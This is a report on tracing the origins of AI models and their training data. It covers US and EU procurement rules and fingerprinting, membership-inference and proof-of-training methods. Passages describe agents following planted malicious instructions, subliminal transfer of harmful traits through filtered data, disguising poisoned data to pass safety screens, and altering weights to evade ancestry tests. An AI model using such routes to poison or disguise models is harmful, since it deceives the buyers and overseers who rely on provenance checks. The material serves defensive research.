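Buyers often use a model's national origin as a proxy for qualities they could test directly. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. A buyer could run the same test on any model without knowing who made it. But testing a model can't show whether a foreign government has influence over its developer, which is the main concern of US procurement rules.

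### Traits inherited from a parent model

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to ask about a model's ancestry even when its training data looks harmless. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The new copy named owls as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers gave harmful answers because of earlier fine-tuning. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly a tenth of ordinary questions. Comparison models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

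The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why a shared base matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models start from, and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's parameters after a small change. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$. Write $J_x$ for the matrix of how the output on $x$ responds to a small change in each parameter. With a squared-error loss, the student's first training step is approximately

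$$\Delta = \eta \sum_x J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta,$$

where $\eta > 0$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \sum_x \lVert J_x\, \delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student doesn't move against the teacher's change and usually moves partly in the same direction, even if every input is about numbers. If the student started from different parameters, the terms would no longer pair up into squares, and the guarantee would fail.

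The calculation covers one small training step, and the students in the experiments trained only on their teacher's outputs, which is rare for commercial models. Still, a data provenance record for the owl-loving student could truthfully list "filtered number sequences" without revealing a problem. Only the model lineage would show that a teacher with the same base had written them. The result is more reassuring about distillation between rival developers. If Moonshot did distill an American model, as US officials allege, Kimi probably did not pick up hidden traits this way, because the two models would have had different bases. It could still have learned whatever the teacher's answers openly contained.

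### Three versions of a US government clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other US agencies use to buy goods and services. It published drafts of a clause for AI purchases in March and June 2026 and issued the final version that fall. All three versions rely on the contractor to control its suppliers. The June draft introduced flow-down clauses, which are contract terms that a supplier must impose on its own suppliers.

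| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, unless the model is incidental or part of a common commercial product | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Origin | American AI only, with no components from non-U.S. entities | Contractors must maximize use of models that U.S. companies develop, manage and operate | Requirements on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
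| Suppliers covered | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own flow-down clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Evidence | Existing commercial documents, on request | Flow-down clauses or signed attestations | Flow-down clauses, attestations and records of the contractor's checks |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned components that non-U.S. entities had made or controlled, so one foreign open-source component could have disqualified an otherwise American product. A contractor had to disclose every AI system it used on the contract within 30 days of winning it, and give 30 days' notice before adding a supplier. Many contractors couldn't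 tell whether they complied. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, objected in *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that sellers have little or no ability to verify where open-source models came from.

The June draft replaced the ban with criteria. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that contractors had to maximize their use of models from companies that were incorporated in the United States and not subject to foreign governments' demands for data. No entity controlled by an adversary government could develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control. The draft also protected trade secrets by not requiring contractors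 to reveal source code or model weights.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) gives the June draft's definitions of the four roles:

- A developer designs, trains or makes available the foundational model.
- A system operator hosts and runs it.
- A system integrator selects, configures and adapts it for a particular use.
- A service provider delivers the finished product to government users.

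One company could hold several roles, and the contractor had to disclose who filled each one. If the contract set no deadline, the contractor had 120 days from starting work. If an agency had bought Cursor with Composer 2 on these terms, Cursor would have been the integrator and the service provider, and Fireworks the operator. Cursor would also have had to name Moonshot as a developer because Moonshot had trained the foundational model, even if Cursor had added very little training of its own. The EU's rules, by contrast, depend on how much compute the modifier used. But if Moonshot had distilled another company's model, the draft would not have required Cursor to name that company, because it would have held none of the four roles.

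Composer 2 would have been harder to classify under the origin criteria, because an American company had done most of the training on a Chinese base model. The June criteria depended on who developed and controlled the core model, and had no compute threshold to settle the question.

### Industry's objections and the final clause

GSA received more than 75 comments by its August 3 deadline. Companies that build products on other firms' models complained that they would be responsible for things they couldn't see. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition wrote that most contractors are integrators or users with no access to a model's training data or architecture. It said that the large model providers offer only non-negotiable standard terms and don't sign flow-down clauses or write attestations for individual contracts, so neither of the draft's two routes to compliance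 would work. The Coalition proposed letting contractors rely on published security certificates instead, or having GSA negotiate with the model providers itself and publish a list of approved ones.

Developers of open models had the opposite complaint. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's warning that a company that publishes a model for download may have no relationship with the government and can't accept its contract terms. The draft would therefore shut such models out of federal contracts. The trade association PSC (2026) also called the flow-down duties unworkable for these developers, although it welcomed the move to risk-based checks on foreign ownership. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

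All of these commenters would save money under weaker rules. But the Coalition's point about access is sound, because a duty to disclose doesn't help if the only company with the information isn't a party to the contract and has no reason to answer.

The final clause did more to address the open developers' objection than the integrators'. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that flow-down duties now reach only subcontractors that handle government data, which excludes a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers. The contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause, and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, where the June draft required due diligence. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours.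 GSA deleted the definitions of the four roles, so the June duty to name the company in each role can't have survived in that form.

Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to "fully open" models, whose developers publish their architecture, weights, code and datasets for inspection. The exception doesn't cover models released only as weights, such as Kimi K2.5, so a contractor offering a product built on that model would still have to address foreign control. GSA has in effect given foreign developers a reason to publish their training data, since they face less scrutiny if they publish everything than if they publish only weights.

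On October 19, 2026, the clause became mandatory for the new contracts it covers. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect without the usual rulemaking. A formal rulemaking with another round of comments is due to follow, but GSA has not given dates. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large program for buying commercial products, in November. Some critics of the drafts were relieved. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several provisions that could keep technology companies out of government work.

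### Is Claude inside the product?

The same week that GSA published its March draft, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, after a dispute over the terms of their sale to the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by early September.

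The government's concern extended to Claude in the Department's information systems whether the Department or a contractor had put it there. This was a problem for contractors, because a product could include Claude even if the contractor had never dealt with Anthropic. A coding tool might offer it as one of several models, as Cursor has done, or a software supplier might call it through a cloud host. To be certain, a contractor had to ask its suppliers, who might have to ask theirs. This request is narrower than one for a full model lineage, since the answer is yes or no, but it still fails if one supplier in the chain doesn't know or doesn't answer.

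The government argues that it can't rely on a supplier that keeps a say over how the military uses its product. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic answers that the law doesn't let the government treat a disagreement over contract terms as a threat. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

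On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government, holding that the Department had "ample support" for its finding of a national security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

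If the ruling stands, contractors will have more to trace than a model's origin or training data. Anthropic is American, so its models would have satisfied a rule against foreign AI. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. A model could be acceptable when a contractor builds it into a product, then become unacceptable after a dispute that doesn't involve the contractor. Keeping a record of which products contain which models helps contractors prepare for that risk, even if nobody is asking for it yet.

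### What private buyers ask

Private buyers usually make their demands through vendor questionnaires. American colleges share one, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, whose fourth version added questions about AI. One question is whether the vendor vetted and verified the training data before training its model. A vendor can answer yes without naming a dataset, and a vendor that bought access to someone else's model may have no basis for an answer.

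Large model providers mostly offer their customers standard documents. The Coalition's comments list the usual ones, including SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls over its services, and certificates under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. These documents cover how a company protects its systems and data, but they don't establish what data trained a model or which model it descends from. The Coalition was arguing that the government should accept the same documents that commercial customers accept, so its account may understate what the largest customers can negotiate in private.

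Surveys mostly measure what buyers say they care about. Cisco's *2024 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries. Ninety-eight percent said outside privacy certificates mattered in their buying decisions. Only 27 percent said their organization had banned generative AI, at least temporarily, and they cited privacy and data security as reasons, not model lineage. The survey is old for this market, and many of those bans have probably ended.

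Documented refusals to buy because of a model's origin come mainly from governments. Besides the Pentagon's order, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. Congress pressured Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor over their use of Chinese models, but none had dropped the models because a customer demanded it. These three cases don't show how common refusals are among private companies, because the companies were chosen for investigation for using Chinese models, which excluded any company that had already refused them.

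### The register that EU banks must keep

Banks and insurers in the EU have to ask about their suppliers' suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology services. For services that support a critical or important function, the register must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. Each company gets a rank, with 1 for the direct supplier, 2 for that supplier's subcontractor, and so on. If a bank assessed loan applications with a vendor's AI tool that ran on a rented model, the vendor would have rank 1 and the company hosting the model would probably have rank 2.

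Regulators found that firms struggled to record even this correctly. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 financial firms, only 6.5 percent of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The trial tested whether firms had filled in the forms properly, so a register could pass and still omit an undisclosed subcontractor. In January 2025 the European Commission rejected a draft rule that would have required firms to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors for critical functions, because the draft went beyond what the Act allowed.

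The registers give regulators a view across the industry that no single buyer has. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors used the registers to designate 19 technology companies as critical providers, bringing them under direct EU oversight. But the Act covers services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers has no such service to register, so its register can be complete without naming the model or its developer.

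## Can anyone check where a model and its training data came from?

Outsiders can sometimes check which model a product descends from, but they can rarely check what data trained it. Buyers and regulators mostly receive the seller's own account, such as an EU data summary, an attestation to GSA or an entry in a bank's register. Researchers have built tests that often identify a finished model's parent if nobody has tried to hide it. A developer can supply stronger evidence by recording or proving what it does during training, but it has to plan for that before training starts.

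| Evidence | What it can establish | Access it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared record, such as an AIBOM | What the supplier claims is in the system | The document | The supplier omits something, doesn't know it or lies |
| Digital signature | Who issued a file, and that nobody has changed it since | The file and the issuer's public key | The signed file can contain anything |
| Weight comparison | That two models share ancestry | Both models' parameters | Distillation, deliberate alteration |
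| Black-box ancestry test | That two models agree more than unrelated models do | Permission to query them | Similar training data, poor comparison models, evasion |
| Membership inference | That a model probably trained on a particular text | Queries, usually with the model's probabilities | Nobody knows the false-positive rate |
| Proof made during training | That a given run turned certain inputs into a certain model | The developer's cooperation from the start | Cost, and inputs whose own origin is unknown |

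### What a bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets and software inside an AI system. It builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), which security teams search to find which products contain a flawed component. Companies mostly exchange these lists in one of two open file formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the software security nonprofit OWASP and the standards body Ecma International. Both formats now have fields for models, datasets, licenses and lineage. They standardize how companies record a parent model so that other companies' software can read the entry, but they don't require companies to record one.

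In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the national cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, published a list of what such a record should contain. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 fields, though the G7 document's own lists add up to 50. The fields cover the record itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance. Each model gets 13 fields, including its name, producer and license.

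The G7 text has no separate field for the parent model. The parent's name goes in a general description, along with the model's abilities and known weaknesses. That description should also name any models used in distillation, which GSA's June draft would not have required. An AIBOM for Composer 2 following this pattern would list Moonshot and Cursor as producers, name Kimi K2.5 as the predecessor and describe the code that Cursor added. Cursor could probably write only that it didn't know what data Moonshot had used for training.

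Friedman and Leiserson object that the list does not set a required minimum. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published minimum elements for ordinary software in 2021, it listed what it considered necessary, so a customer could call a file incomplete if it lacked any of them. The G7 text states that its minimum elements "are not mandatory", so a supplier can leave out the parent model, the training data or both and still claim to follow the guidelines. Some fields, such as "security controls", are also too open-ended to compare across companies. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement by the French agency ANSSI, one of the sponsors, calls the list "minimum requirements", although the G7 text says it creates none.

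The G7 group wanted to be able to revise the list as the technology and its members' laws change, and a voluntary list is easier to revise than a rule. But a minimum standard can also be revised. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has updated the 2021 software list because tools have improved and customers can now ask for more.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller core instead. It would include each model's name, version, license, supplier, original developer and parent models, and each dataset's name, version, license, supplier and creator. They leave the data's original source, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history for later because companies can't yet record them consistently. Those four items are most of what a buyer worried about data provenance wants to know. The largest developers also treat them as trade secrets, so they will often be missing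 for the most widely used models.

The memo proposes making companies mark each gap in the record as a "known unknown". That would be better than leaving it blank, because a buyer who finds no entry for synthetic data can't tell whether the developer used none, didn't know or didn't say. But the supplier would still be the only source for everything else in the record.

### What a signature proves

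A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single parameter of a model produces a completely different code. To sign a model, a developer computes its hash and combines it with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for labeling digital content, notes in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that bills of materials in the SPDX 2.3 format are unsigned. An attacker who swaps a component can therefore also change the hash listed for it. The coalition recommends signing the bill of materials as well as the model.

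A signature doesn't reveal what went into the file. Cursor could have signed Composer 2 on launch day without naming Kimi, and the signature would have passed every check. The hash can reveal when a company has renamed an open model and shipped it unaltered, because the file will have the same hash as the original. But even one step of fine-tuning changes the hash, and so does compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware. Customers who use a model through the seller's servers have no file to check.

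A developer can also hash its training data, which commits the developer to one version without publishing the contents. Anyone who later gets access to the data can confirm that it is the same version. Friedman and Leiserson warn that hashing is difficult for very large datasets and for loose collections of documents, which describes much of the text used to train language models.

### Comparing the weights

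Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only a little, so they stay measurably close to the original model's, unlike the parameters of two models trained from different random starting values. Comparing parameters one by one is unreliable because a developer can reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, or remove whole layers. Researchers instead compare summaries that stay similar after such changes.

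He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce each model to eight numbers:

1. From each layer, take the gate matrix, the block of parameters that controls how strongly the layer passes on each of its signals.
2. Compute the matrix's largest singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$.
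3. Combine the shares into $f = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$. If $n$ directions matter equally, $f$ equals $n$, and if one direction dominates, $f$ is close to 1.
4. Divide the layers into eight consecutive blocks and average $f$ within each.
5. Compute the squared correlation between the two models' sets of eight numbers. A value near 1 suggests common ancestry.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version scored 0.97, while the most similar unrelated pair in the same test scored 0.23. The researchers then tried 120 pairs drawn from 25 models, with 0.9 as the cutoff. The method recognized 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. It uses only eight numbers, and He and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated models in a large collection could match by coincidence.

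*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares much more of each model, and also works when the models differ in size or in how they split text into tokens. Its distance runs from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. A hundred steps of fine-tuning moved one small model about 0.02 from its parent. Averaging a base model with its instruction-tuned version gave a model about 0.14 from each, so the distance can reveal both parents of a merge. It can't show which of two related models came first.

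Ritch tested the distance on 150 pairs of models that other researchers had labeled as related or unrelated. It correctly identified 58 of the 60 related pairs at a cutoff that allowed a false-positive rate of 1 percent. He believes one of the two misses was a labeling mistake. The other involved a small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained at length by distillation. The method made no false matches among the 90 unrelated pairs, but that is a small sample and the cutoff came from the same data, so the false-positive rate on new models could be higher than 1 percent.

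Comparing models' weights reveals little about their training data. Ritch compared two training runs of the research model Pythia that began with the same parameters and used nearly identical text. By the end, their weights were 1.55 apart, almost as far apart as those of unrelated models.

Experts also disagree about which models should count as related. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and separated those that share a base from those that only belong to the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen that Alibaba trained separately. Older weight tests scored many same-series pairs as low as independent ones. The paper reported that its own score, which compares the overall magnitude of the parameters layer by layer, ranked a same-series pair above an independent pair 85 percent of the time. Ritch got 77 percent when he reran that score,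 and 89 percent with his own method. Rules on foreign control, such as GSA's, depend on who developed a model, so a test that detects the developer's style could be as useful for those rules as one that detects shared weights.

Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would cost about $30, not counting the time to download them. He also surveyed models on Hugging Face and found several whose stated parents may be wrong. Getting the weights is harder than comparing them, since an auditor could have compared Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 this way only if Cursor had handed over its weights.

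### Questioning the model

A tester without the weights can send the same prompts to both models and count how often they agree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester picks $T$ random snippets of text that have no obvious continuation, and records the next token from the suspected parent $f$ and the suspected child $g$. Their agreement is

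$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right],$$

the fraction of prompts on which both models gave the same token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester measures how often the child agrees with several control models, which resemble the parent but can't be ancestors. The tester concludes that the child descends from the parent only if $\mu$ is significantly higher than the agreement with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

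Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The child agrees with the suspected parent on 50 percent of the prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. The usual test for two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 / 1000}} \approx 4.5,$$

a gap that luck would produce only a few times in a million. It could still have another cause, such as two companies training on the same public code.

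Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the actual parent-child pairs. In the larger of their two collections, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of pairs found from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of identified parents that were correct from 95 to 92 percent, because a bigger sample also picks up faint similarities unrelated to descent. Poor controls reduced accuracy much more. With only four controls, chosen at random, fewer than one in ten of the parents identified in that collection were correct. If all the controls are general models, any two coding models will look related.

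*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether one model was derived from another. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 on which the parent model strongly favours the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. Sharing these unusual mistakes suggests a common origin, as it would in two students' exam papers. In one demonstration, a fine-tuned child gave the parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. The tester needs detailed access to the parent but only ordinary text answers from the suspect.

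Across 770 pairs from 56 models, *Stemma*'s method recognized 87.8 percent of related pairs with a 1 percent false positive rate. The earlier test by Nikolić and colleagues recognized 19.4 percent of the same pairs. Much of that gap came from formatting. Some parent models received plain text, while many of the suspected descendants received the same questions in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best of the older tests recognized 81.6 percent and *Stemma*'s recognized 89.8 percent. Commercial products add their own instructions to a user's question, so the older tests would usually face the conditions that hurt them.

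A false-positive rate of 1 percent is still too high for searching a model hub. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models descend from a certain parent. A test as accurate as *Stemma* would flag about 88 of them, along with 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged models would be false positives. The same score is stronger evidence when there is already a reason to suspect a link, such as the model identifier Fynn found in Cursor's traffic. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using a score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and suggest considering it alongside licenses and development records.

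The developer of the parent model can run a test with a firmer statistical basis. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) builds on the observation that later training examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones. A developer that recorded the order of its training examples can check whether a suspect model's behavior correlates with that order. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model's behavior should correlate with the order only by chance. Moonshot could run this test on Composer 2 if it kept the right logs, but a customer couldn't.

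### Distillation and deliberate evasion

Weight comparison can't detect the teacher of a distilled model, because distillation passes no parameters from teacher to student. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1. When He and colleagues tested this model, their comparison linked it to Qwen with a score of 0.98, but the method could not have found R1.

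Black-box tests may detect that a student model resembles its teacher, but shared weights or similar training data can cause the same resemblance. Ritch suggests comparing weights as well, since models that behave alike but have unrelated weights are more likely to involve distillation. Errors are still possible, as one output-based method he examined placed separately trained models from the same lab too close together because they behave alike. Neither kind of test could settle the US officials' claim that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model, though a strong resemblance would support it.

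None of these studies shows how well the tests would work against someone determined to evade them. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to, as did Zhang, Safronov and Martin. In a study by He and colleagues, deliberately altering a model's weights lowered the similarity to 0.89, just under the cutoff of 0.9 they had used in a slightly different version of the test. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent, though a careful match is good evidence that it descends from another.

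The results in *Stemma* may also not hold for much larger models, since its models had at most 14 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Cursor's training of Composer 2 adds to the uncertainty because it was far heavier than most fine-tuning.

### Was this text in the training data?

Language models tend to predict text they trained on better than text they didn't. In a membership inference test, the tester measures how well a model predicts an article and, if it does unusually well, concludes that the article was in the training data. But a model may also predict an article well because the writing is conventional or because other sites quoted it. A positive result is evidence only if the tester knows how often the test flags articles the model didn't train on.

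If a publisher tests 10,000 articles that were not in a model's training data, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 500 of them, which would look like strong evidence in court. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it will flag about 10. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should judge these tests at false-positive rates of 0.1 percent or lower, and found that most earlier methods did poorly at those rates.

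Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, make the stronger objection that nobody outside the company can find the test's false-positive rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the disputed article and counting how often the test still flagged the article. An outsider doesn't have the rest of the training data, and the retraining would cost far too much.

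Researchers have tried easier substitutes. Some run the test on articles written after the model was trained, but those differ from older articles in subject and vocabulary, so a low error rate on them may not apply to the disputed article. Others use unpublished drafts of the same article, but this also fails because publishing an article changes what other people write, and the model may have learned from their quotations and summaries. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag items that merely resemble the training data. A company accused on such evidence could run the same test on similar documents it never used and show the judge the false alarms.

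Zhang, Das and colleagues describe a sound alternative. Before publishing each article, the publisher attaches a random nine-digit number to it. Later it measures how well the model predicts that number in its place, compared with all the other numbers it could have drawn. If the model was never exposed to the number, there is nothing special about the one the publisher happened to draw. The chance that it lands among the best $k$ of $N$ possibilities is at most

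$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

With a billion possible numbers, the chance of landing in the best 1,000 by luck is at most one in a million. A publisher that did this for 10,000 articles could expect about 0.01 false alarms, compared with 500 in the earlier example. This method works where the others fail because the calculation requires no knowledge of the developer's data.

The publisher has to plant the numbers in advance, so this can't help with anything already online. A developer could strip them out, and a number that appears only once may leave no measurable trace. Detecting the numbers also doesn't show where the developer got the article, which may have come from a copy on another site.

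Two other methods are sound for the same reason. An owner can add a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, to its text before publication. The owner can also get the model to reproduce long passages word for word, which would almost never happen by chance. GEMA had such evidence in its Munich case against OpenAI.

All these methods test one known text at a time, so a buyer can't use them to find out everything a model was trained on.

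### Evidence made during training

Developers already log the settings and results of their training runs. These logs could become a provenance record, but according to *yProv4ML* (2025), common tools such as MLflow store information in proprietary formats and do little to record lineage. The paper proposes software that writes the same information in an open provenance format and requires few changes to the developer's code.

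A log is still only the developer's word unless someone can check it. One way is to save regular copies of the model during training and let an auditor repeat randomly chosen stretches. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 5 percent of them. An auditor who repeats 50 has a

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

chance of hitting at least one false stretch, for half a percent of the original compute. The chips don't reproduce every calculation exactly, so the auditor has to accept small differences, and a forger may be able to hide within that tolerance. The auditor also needs to see the data and the weights, which many developers would refuse.

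Secure hardware could let a buyer check where a model came from without trusting the developer's log. Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. A training program running there could add the hashes of the data, the parent model and the finished model to a signed report. The buyer would still have to trust the chip maker and the design of the program.

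Running a finished model this way seems to slow it only modestly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7 percent for most typical queries, mainly from moving data between the processor and the AI chip. That figure may not apply to training a large model, because training spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

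Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes hash-like commitments to the data and the model, then proves that the training procedure produced the model from the data, without revealing either. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system that checks a proof in a fraction of a second. For an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, producing a proof took about 15 minutes per training step, so a run of 100,000 steps would need almost three years of proving. Kimi K2.5 has about 100,000 times as many parameters, so this approach was far from practical for large models in 2024.

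Proof of one training run doesn't cover earlier ones. Cursor could in principle have proved that it made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 and a particular set of code. But unless Moonshot had also proved how it trained Kimi, Cursor's proof would show nothing about the data behind Kimi. A proof also covers only a dataset's hash, so someone, such as a certifier, still has to inspect the dataset to find out what it contains and who had the right to use it.

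### Models with complete records

A few developers avoid the problem by publishing everything. The nonprofit EleutherAI released its Pythia models with their training data and many intermediate copies, which let Ritch measure two runs step by step. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, did something similar in November 2025 with OLMo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2.5. Full openness therefore isn't limited to very small models. But these are research projects, and they have less to lose from disclosure than a company that licensed its data or wants to keep rivals from copying it.

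*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, a project that tries to make such records routine by providing a common format and a registry where developers can publish them. Each dataset gets a record of its origin, custody and license at a stable address. A model's record links to the datasets used to train it, gives the number of tokens from each, and states whether the disclosure is complete, partial or withheld. In November 2026 the project published a demonstration with a tiny model, in which the software creates the record as a step in building the model. This makes developers less likely to forget the record and makes it easier for outsiders to compare with others.

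Sourcelume doesn't certify developers' claims or judge whether they are true. Its creators tested the dataset format on a Danish text collection by checking entries against the tables in the collection's own report. That is a good test of the format, but any mistake in the report would have been copied into the record. Licenses are a particular weak point because popular dataset hosting sites often don't list any.

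### Data that passes inspection

A complete record of harmless-looking data doesn't guarantee a harmless model. In the owl experiment described earlier, a model trained only on filtered numbers still picked up its teacher's preference. Harmful traits passed through the filter in the same way. An attacker could also try to exploit this weakness, for example by rewriting harmful training data until it passed a copy of the developer's safety screen.

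A developer that unknowingly bought such data could list it accurately, sign the list and prove that it had trained on exactly those files. Its customers would have a correct provenance record for a damaged model and would find the damage only by testing how the model behaves.

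## What did tracing rules do to the drug supply chain?

Since 1988 the United States has required some drug wholesalers to document where their drugs came from. This duty fell on smaller wholesalers but not the large ones that supplied them. In 2006 a court blocked the strictest version of the rule because the smaller companies had no way to comply. A 2013 federal law extends the duty to the whole supply chain, while the European Union relies on a central database. In Florida the number of licensed wholesalers fell by almost a third after the state tightened its rules, but nobody has separated the effect of tracing from the effects of the state's other reforms.

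### The pedigree rule and its exemption

Congress passed the Prescription Drug Marketing Act after its investigators found that secondary wholesalers had handled most of the counterfeit, stolen, expired or fraudulently obtained drugs on the market. Secondary wholesalers buy mainly from other wholesalers and make their money from discounts. When a manufacturer cuts a drug's price to meet a quarterly sales target, they buy as much of the drug as they can and resell it below the regular price, sometimes to the country's largest wholesalers.

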